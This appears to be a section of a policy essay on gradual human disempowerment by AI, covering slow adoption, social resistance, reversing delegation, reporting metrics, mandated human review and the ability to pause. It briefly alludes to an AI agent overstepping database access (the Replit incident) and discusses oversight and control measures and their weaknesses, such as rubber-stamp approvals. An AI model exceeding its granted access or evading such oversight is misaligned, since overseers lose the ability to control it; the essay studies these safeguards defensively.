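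### Slow adoption and social resistance

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without escaping their control. The comparison is meant both as a prediction and as advice on how to treat AI. Narayanan's accompanying slides distinguish between the invention of a method, the products built on it, and the spread of those products through society. That spread requires people to learn new skills and organisations to change how they work. An article by O'Reilly gives an example from 2025, when 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users were using its reasoning models on a given day.

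This is a good reason to doubt that a hospital or a tax office will hand over its decisions as soon as a model can make them. It is much less reassuring about AI companies, whose staff know the models well and test them on their own work first. At Anthropic, Claude came to lead a quarter of the research within months. A technology can spread very quickly through the few organisations that build it even if the rest of the economy adopts it slowly.

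Narayanan seems to have become more cautious about this exception. The O'Reilly article quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would follow the same slow pattern as other advances. In his conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

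Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that accounts of gradual decline leave out people's reactions. In Kulveit and colleagues' paper, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and little counteracts them. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects strikes, protests and political movements, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He also doubts that one process would disempower everyone everywhere, because countries differ.

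Resistance seems likely, but Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also describes how early choices become hard to undo. In 1846, Parliament settled a dispute between British railways over the distance between the rails, and the choice lasted because replacing track and trains would have cost so much. If AI becomes equally embedded, people may be unable to go back even if they object strongly.

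### Taking powers back

Organisations sometimes reverse a handover. Replit restricted its agent's access to live databases after the Lemkin incident, Microsoft now leaves index creation in Azure off by default, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its actions are repeatedly blocked. These cases count against any claim that delegation only increases.

In all of these cases, though, the old arrangement still existed and was easy to restore. Anthropic's 14-day wait is stronger evidence, because the company loses research time to it. But the wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time.

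Gwern gives an example of a commitment that weakened under pressure. The US military had long said a person would stay in control of its drones, but the Air Force then struggled to recruit enough pilots to oversee them. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers discussed autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

When competition rewards handing work to automated systems, courts and regulators are better placed than individual companies to reverse this, because they can impose the same rule on every company at once. After the SCHUFA ruling, no German bank could gain an advantage by arguing that a credit score it almost always followed wasn't a decision. Rules like this work best while companies still have staff who can do the work themselves.

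### Reporting, human involvement and the ability to pause

Toner and colleagues favour better reporting, because outsiders depend almost entirely on what AI companies choose to publish. They suggest tracking how often people review or interrupt AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public models. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's influence on society, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

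Companies will object that such figures reveal trade secrets. Some of the figures also describe what has already happened, and they may not settle the dispute about where automation is heading. They would still help a regulator that doesn't need to settle it. If staff are reviewing half as much of the AI's work as a year ago, the regulator has reason to ask why, whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

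A government could also require a minimum of human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more value companies lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. The loss also grows as AI improves. A law requiring the one-hour check would have taken up 10% of a company's time with the old model and 50% with the new one.

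A broad requirement could also produce meaningless approvals, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. A narrower rule would take less effort and probably be more useful. It could leave routine work to software but require people to write the release tests, grant access rights and approve changes to the monitoring code. Inspectors could plant errors to see whether those people were paying attention.

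The ability to pause would protect people against problems that neither reports nor reviewers had caught. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds so that people could examine the new tool it had produced. A modern developer could likewise pause after each new model until staff had finished testing it. The objection is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A joint pause would need a way to check that everyone had stopped. The largest training runs are easier to detect than small experiments because they need so many processors.

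A pause also has to be practical. If Google disconnects the AI from a cooling plant, the plant goes back to its old rules, but a company whose agents maintain its software may have nothing to fall back on. It could find out by running one service without agents for a day. If the engineers couldn't keep it going, the company would learn this before an emergency, while some people who used to do the work were still there to teach the others.
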